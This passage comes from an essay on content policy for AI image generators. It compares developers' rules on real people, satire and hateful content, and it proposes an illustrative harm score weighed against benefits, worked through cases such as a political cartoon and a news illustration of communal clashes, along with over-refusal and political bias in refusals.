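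| Real people | Bans using a likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity (consent and deception) | Bans misleading impersonation (deception) and humiliating or harassing people (target) | Bans undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive (deception) and harassing or insulting people (target) | Bans deceptive impersonation (deception) and defamatory portrayals (target) |
| Intimate images of real people | Banned without consent (consent) | Banned without consent (consent) | Banned without consent (consent) | Banned, with no stated exception for consent (target) |
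| Satire | No stated exemption | Exempts clearly disclosed satire from the impersonation rule (deception) | May make exceptions for artistic work (likely use) | No stated exemption |
| Hateful content | Bans harassment and hate-based violence (target and likely use) | Bans promoting hateful behaviour or discrimination (target and likely use) | Bans hate speech (target) | No rule that names it |

Apart from intimate images, the rules on real people depend heavily on deception. OpenAI's rule on likeness applies only if the person hasn't consented and the result could confuse people about what is authentic, so an obvious caricature is allowed. OpenAI's system cards *ChatGPT Images 2.0* and *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, which set out each model's risks and safeguards, similarly warn that greater realism could allow "more convincing deepfakes" unless safeguards prevent it.

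OpenAI has loosened some of its rules on images and tightened others. In March 2025 it began to allow pictures of famous people who had not opted out, and relaxed its filter on hateful symbols, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*. Four months later, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit a picture of a real person without their explicit consent, whether or not the result could fool anyone.

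In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about "disrespectful" videos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes the company's view that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. That reason applies whether or not a video deceives anyone. If everyone had such control, politicians could veto satire of themselves, and OpenAI's current policy doesn't go that far.

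Similarly, xAI responded to public criticism in January 2026 by blocking Grok on X from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. That restriction covers pictures like the one of Matilde Siracusano, which the EU's ban probably doesn't cover.

OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is unusual because it can apply to content that is true and clearly labelled. According to *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, the ban covers written, audio or visual messages produced at scale that support or oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use AI to draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI says the ban is meant to give society more time to adapt to AI. The ban would cover a thousand labelled cartoons of a candidate made for mass posting, but probably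 not one cartoon made for a blog.

Mass posting can give a false impression of public opinion, which Anthropic treats as a form of deception. Its policy forbids fake accounts and outlets that mislead people about "how widely a view is held".

The companies differ most on hateful content. Google's guidelines for Gemini rule out suggestions that protected groups are less than human, including malicious comparisons to animals, so they clearly cover a cartoon of a minority as vermin. OpenAI's policy has no separate rule on hateful pictures, so someone who wanted to prohibit the cartoon would have to argue that it amounts to harassment or promotes violence. SpaceXSI bans "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities", which may or may not include the cartoon.

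A system's behavior can also differ from its developer's written rules. Google acknowledges that Gemini may sometimes produce content that violates its guidelines, and other systems may refuse pictures that their developers' rules allow.

None of these rules mentions pretexts. Bans on inciting or facilitating violence come closest, but they target users who want violence. They fit less well when a user wants a dramatic picture that other people later cite as a reason to attack someone.

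### An illustrative score

A simple score can combine the four routes to harm. For each route, multiply three numbers:

- *P*, the probability that the picture does harm by that route
- *S*, the severity of the harm if it happens
- *A*, the share of that harm that is added harm

Then add the results:

Score = sum of *P* × *S* × *A* over all routes

An AI system might be asked for a realistic video of a real mayor confessing to fraud, or for a cartoon that draws a minority as vermin. The numbers below are invented. Severity is on an arbitrary scale, where 100 might mean a mayor losing office over a crime that never happened.

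| Picture and route | *P* | *S* | *A* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor: belief | 0.05 | 100 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Mayor: influence without belief | 0.1 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Mayor: total** | | | | **3.6** |
| Cartoon: belief | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Cartoon: pretext | 0.1 | 60 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Cartoon: depiction harm | 0.3 | 10 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| **Cartoon: total** | | | | **4.2** |

A probability (*P*) of 0.05 means that if 1,000 people asked for a video like the mayor's, about 50 of the videos would do harm by deceiving someone. A system that counted only harm caused by belief would score the video 3.0 and the cartoon 0, so it would treat the cartoon as harmless.

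Suppose a label halves the harm that comes from belief. The score for the video falls from 3.6 to 2.1, while the score for the cartoon stays at 4.2 because nobody thought the cartoon was real. A reduction that large is plausible for a prominent warning like the ones in the John Carter experiments. A small label on a social media post would probably do less.

Which total is higher depends on the numbers used. If the mayor's opponents might also use the video as a pretext for threats, that could add 0.05 × 60 × 0.3 = 0.9, which would bring the unlabelled video to 4.5 and put it above the cartoon. The cartoon's total would be much lower if it appeared only on a forum full of similar pictures, where members of the minority seldom saw it. With a *P* of 0.05 for depiction harm and an *A* of 0.1 for pretext, it would be 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. A label changes only some of the terms, whichever picture scores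 higher.

The score also leaves out a picture's benefits. A fake confession might help a town train its staff to recognise scams, while a cartoon of people as vermin has little benefit. A system should compare the expected harm with the expected benefit rather than refuse everything above a fixed score.

Other image generators make the decision matter less, but they don't change which choice is better. If 80% of refused users would get the same picture elsewhere, a refusal prevents only 20% of the harm and 20% of the benefit.

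The choice can change if malicious users are more persistent than honest ones. Suppose that 90% of malicious users go elsewhere after a refusal but only 50% of honest ones do. Refusing then prevents 10% of the harm but loses half the benefit, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is more than five times the benefit. But if every developer reasoned this way, each might supply a harmful picture because the others would. Laws that bind all of them, such as the EU's ban on systems that make sexual images without consent, avoid this problem for the worst content.

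### Questions about a request

A system can't measure these quantities, but it can answer simpler questions that bear on them:

| Question | What helps to answer it | What the answer mostly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the picture? | Names, uploaded photographs, descriptions of a group | Depiction harm, and the target of any pretext |
| Did they consent? | The user's statement, or a check with the person | Depiction harm |
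| What act could someone cite the picture for? | The accusation or threat in the scene | Pretext |
| Is there a live conflict? | The place and date, and recent news | Belief and pretext |
| Would a label help? | The style and the likely audience | Belief |
| How easily could the user get it elsewhere? | How specific the picture is | Added harm |

An AI system should consider who appears in a picture and how the picture portrays them. A private person usually has more to lose than a head of state, who has a press office and chose public life. A cartoon about a minister's budget criticises a decision, but one that mocks her ethnicity also attacks everyone who shares it.

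Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that Sora users who upload pictures of people must first state that those people consented. Users can easily lie, but they can't then claim they didn't know the rule. Consent also covers only particular uses. A man who lets a friend animate his photograph for a birthday party hasn't agreed to appear in a video confessing to fraud. An AI system should treat consent as essential for intimate images, but its absence should hardly matter when the request is for criticism of a politician's public conduct.

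The AI system has to identify a specific harmful act that the picture could make more likely. Attacking the hotel where the men in the picture live is an act with a target, whereas anger about immigration is an attitude that people are free to hold. Voting for someone else, joining a lawful protest and refusing to buy a product are not harms, even if the picture makes them more likely.

A fake picture of a mob in a hospital is more dangerous two days after a stabbing than in a quiet month, because people are angry and have less time to check. A system could search the web to find out whether a conflict is under way, as OpenAI's Images 2.0 can already do while it works on a picture. Google's guidelines for Gemini cover part of this risk by ruling out "inaccurate news about ongoing violence" that could endanger people.

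**Labels.** A label can protect people only if the harm depends on someone thinking the picture might be real. Otherwise, it only gives the developer an excuse. Even when a label can help, an obviously artificial style is often better, because copies of the picture keep the style but may lose the label.

An AI system should consider whether similar pictures are already available. The internet has many pictures of generic angry crowds, so one more adds little. A realistic picture of a named headteacher hitting a pupil in a recognisable classroom is much harder to find elsewhere. The more closely a picture fits a particular person, place and week, the larger the share of its harm that existing pictures probably couldn't have caused.

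### A satire and a news illustration

A week before an election, a user asks for a cartoon of their president as a toddler smashing a toy parliament. The president has not consented, but the cartoon criticizes how he uses public power. At most, people might cite it as a reason to vote against him or laugh at him. An election isn't a violent conflict, and it makes political satire more valuable. A label would add little because no viewer could think the scene happened.

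On the same invented scale, the cartoon might score 0.002 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.1 for belief and 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2 for depiction harm. The total is 0.3, so the system should make the cartoon.

Most of the developers' rules would allow this cartoon if read sensibly. Anthropic's exemption for clearly disclosed satire protects it most directly. Google's policy forbids "the insulting of others", which would cover most political cartoons if taken literally, so the user would depend on the exception for artistic work. SpaceXSI's rule against portraying someone in a false light shouldn't apply, since nobody would take the toddler as a claim of fact. OpenAI would have reason to object if the user wanted 500 versions, each for a different group of voters.

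Small changes to the request can change the answer. If the user wants a photograph of the president in handcuffs and promises to write "satire" in the caption, the harm from people believing it becomes much larger, because others can copy the picture without the caption. The system could offer to draw the arrest as a cartoon instead. If the user wants the president drawn as an animal that racists use as an insult for his ethnic group, the cartoon demeans the whole group, and a different style wouldn't help.

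The news illustration is a harder case. Suppose an editor has an accurate article about clashes the previous night between two religious communities in a named town, but no photographs. She asks for a realistic picture of the fighting and promises to label it. Her purpose is honest, and Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentions journalism among the uses that may qualify for exceptions.

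Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues might see little harm in such a picture. They rated AI pictures of a knife attack on a train in eastern England in November 2025 as narrowly inaccurate, because verified witnesses suggested the scenes matched what had happened. People who acted on the pictures would probably have done the same after seeing real photographs.

But a picture of the clashes has to show particular people as the attackers. If the article reports violence on both sides and the picture shows men from one community beating a man from the other, the picture adds an accusation that isn't in the article. People who want revenge could cite it that evening, and the newspaper's name would make it more credible. Even an accurate picture could serve as a pretext, though it would add less risk if real footage were already circulating.

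The system should decline to fabricate a picture of the fighting, because the conflict is ongoing, the picture would show two recognisable groups, and a label might be lost when the image is copied. It could instead make a labelled drawing of a burnt-out shop with no people in it, or a map of where the clashes took place. Either would give the editor an illustration without depicting an attacker.

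If a user wants a picture for an article on rising rents, the system could simply make and label one of an invented tenant at a kitchen table. The picture would not attack any group, and readers who missed the label would not be misled about anything important.

### Satire, protest and over-refusal

The most serious objection to counting pretexts is that almost anything can be one. Someone could cite a picture of dead fish in a river as a reason to sabotage a factory, or a cartoon of a police chief as a reason to attack officers. A cautious company could refuse most protest art and satire on these grounds.

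Multiplying by probability helps in principle. If one picture of dead fish in 100,000 led to sabotage with a severity of 100, and the picture added 30% of that harm, its score would be 0.00001 × 100 × 0.3 = 0.0003, which almost any benefit would outweigh. But a system can't reliably distinguish a probability of 0.00001 from one of 0.01, which would make the score a thousand times higher. A language model can also generate a story in which any picture leads to violence, which may make violence seem more likely than it is.

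The system therefore needs limits that don't rely on fine estimates:

- It should count a pretext only if the picture points to a specific harmful act against an identifiable target.
- There should also be a live conflict, or evidence that similar pictures have led to such acts before. Cunliffe-Jones's method likewise requires evidence of past harm.
- The embarrassment of officials, companies and governments over their conduct should count for very little.
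- If a change of style, name or setting would remove most of the harm, the system should offer it before refusing.

These limits would let some harmful pictures through. Before September 2024, a system following them would have found no current conflict over pets in Springfield, Ohio, and would have drawn Trump cuddling a duck. That seems acceptable, because those pictures probably added little to the harm and a rule strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of ordinary political humour.

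Developers have reason to watch for over-refusal because the harm it does is hard to see. Newspapers that would cover a fake that starts a riot don't cover the many cartoons that people gave up trying to make. When OpenAI relaxed its rules in 2025, its employee Joanne Jang described the change as a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm, according to Global Village Space. A company concerned about over-refusal should regularly have people review samples of both its refusals and the pictures it allowed.

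### What a system cannot see

A system sees the request and perhaps the conversation around it, but it doesn't see what happens to the picture afterwards. The user may lie about their purpose, and an honest user's picture may end up with someone else.

Asking users about their purpose helps less than one might expect. Suppose that 5% of the people who ask for a realistic confession by a real mayor want to deceive someone. If half of them say they are making a film, and so do 60% of the honest users, the chance that a self-described film-maker wants to deceive is

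(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 4.2%

The system has learned almost nothing from the answer. It would learn more by offering an alternative. Suppose it offers to make the same video with an invented mayor, and 80% of honest users accept but only 5% of deceivers do. About 0.3% of those who accept are then deceivers, and the video they receive is much less dangerous because it doesn't accuse a real person. The alternative doesn't help honest users who need the real mayor, such as someone satirizing that mayor's record, though a cartoon might suit some of them.

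Developers can also learn from what happens after a request is granted. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI uses image and audio searches to trace videos back to Sora. Google lets adults report pictures and videos of themselves made with the Gemini app without their explicit consent. If complaints often follow one type of request, the developer can raise its estimate of the harm from that type. But complaints are a biased sample, because a woman can't report a picture she has never seen, and a minority group has no single person who can complain on its behalf.

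An AI system will have some uncertainty about how an image will be used, and this doesn't always favour refusal. A locksmith can't know what a customer will do with a new key either, but we accept this because most customers are honest and the law punishes burglars. The same reasoning supports making most political pictures and being much stricter about sexual images of real people, where the harm is severe and very few requests without consent have a good purpose.

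### Uneven refusals

Refusals may also fall more heavily on one political side. This can happen in two ways, which call for different responses.

If a system refuses 6% of requests for cartoons of left-wing leaders and 2% of otherwise identical requests for cartoons of right-wing leaders, it is biased. Developers can test for this with pairs of requests that differ only in the party or politician, and can publish the refusal rates. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes work to measure and prevent political bias in Claude's responses to political questions, and similar tests could cover requests for pictures.

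A system might also treat matching requests the same way and still refuse one side more often, because that side asks for more of what the rules forbid. In the Canadian election data, the detector flagged a much larger share of images from right-leaning accounts than from left-leaning ones. If the same held for requests, a rule that refused 4% of each side's pictures would refuse far more requests from the right. Users who see only their own side's complaints may reasonably suspect bias, though this isn't bias in the same sense.

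The question about live conflict could also introduce bias, since people disagree about which tensions are dangerous. A developer could rely less on judgement by using public signs of violence, such as reports from several news organisations or an official state of emergency. It should also set a date on which any extra restriction ends, or a temporary precaution could become a lasting ban on pictures about a subject.

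Rules on hateful content are the hardest case. Google's guidelines and Anthropic's policy both protect characteristics such as race and religion, but neither lists party membership. A rule against comparing protected groups to animals will therefore block more pictures from campaigners against immigration than from campaigners for it. Comparing requests that differ only in the party named wouldn't reveal this difference, because it comes from which groups the rule protects.

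The rule should restrict only how people portray a group, leaving them free to argue about policy. If someone wants less immigration, an AI system should decline to depict migrants as rats but should readily make a cartoon of a minister asleep beside an open border gate.
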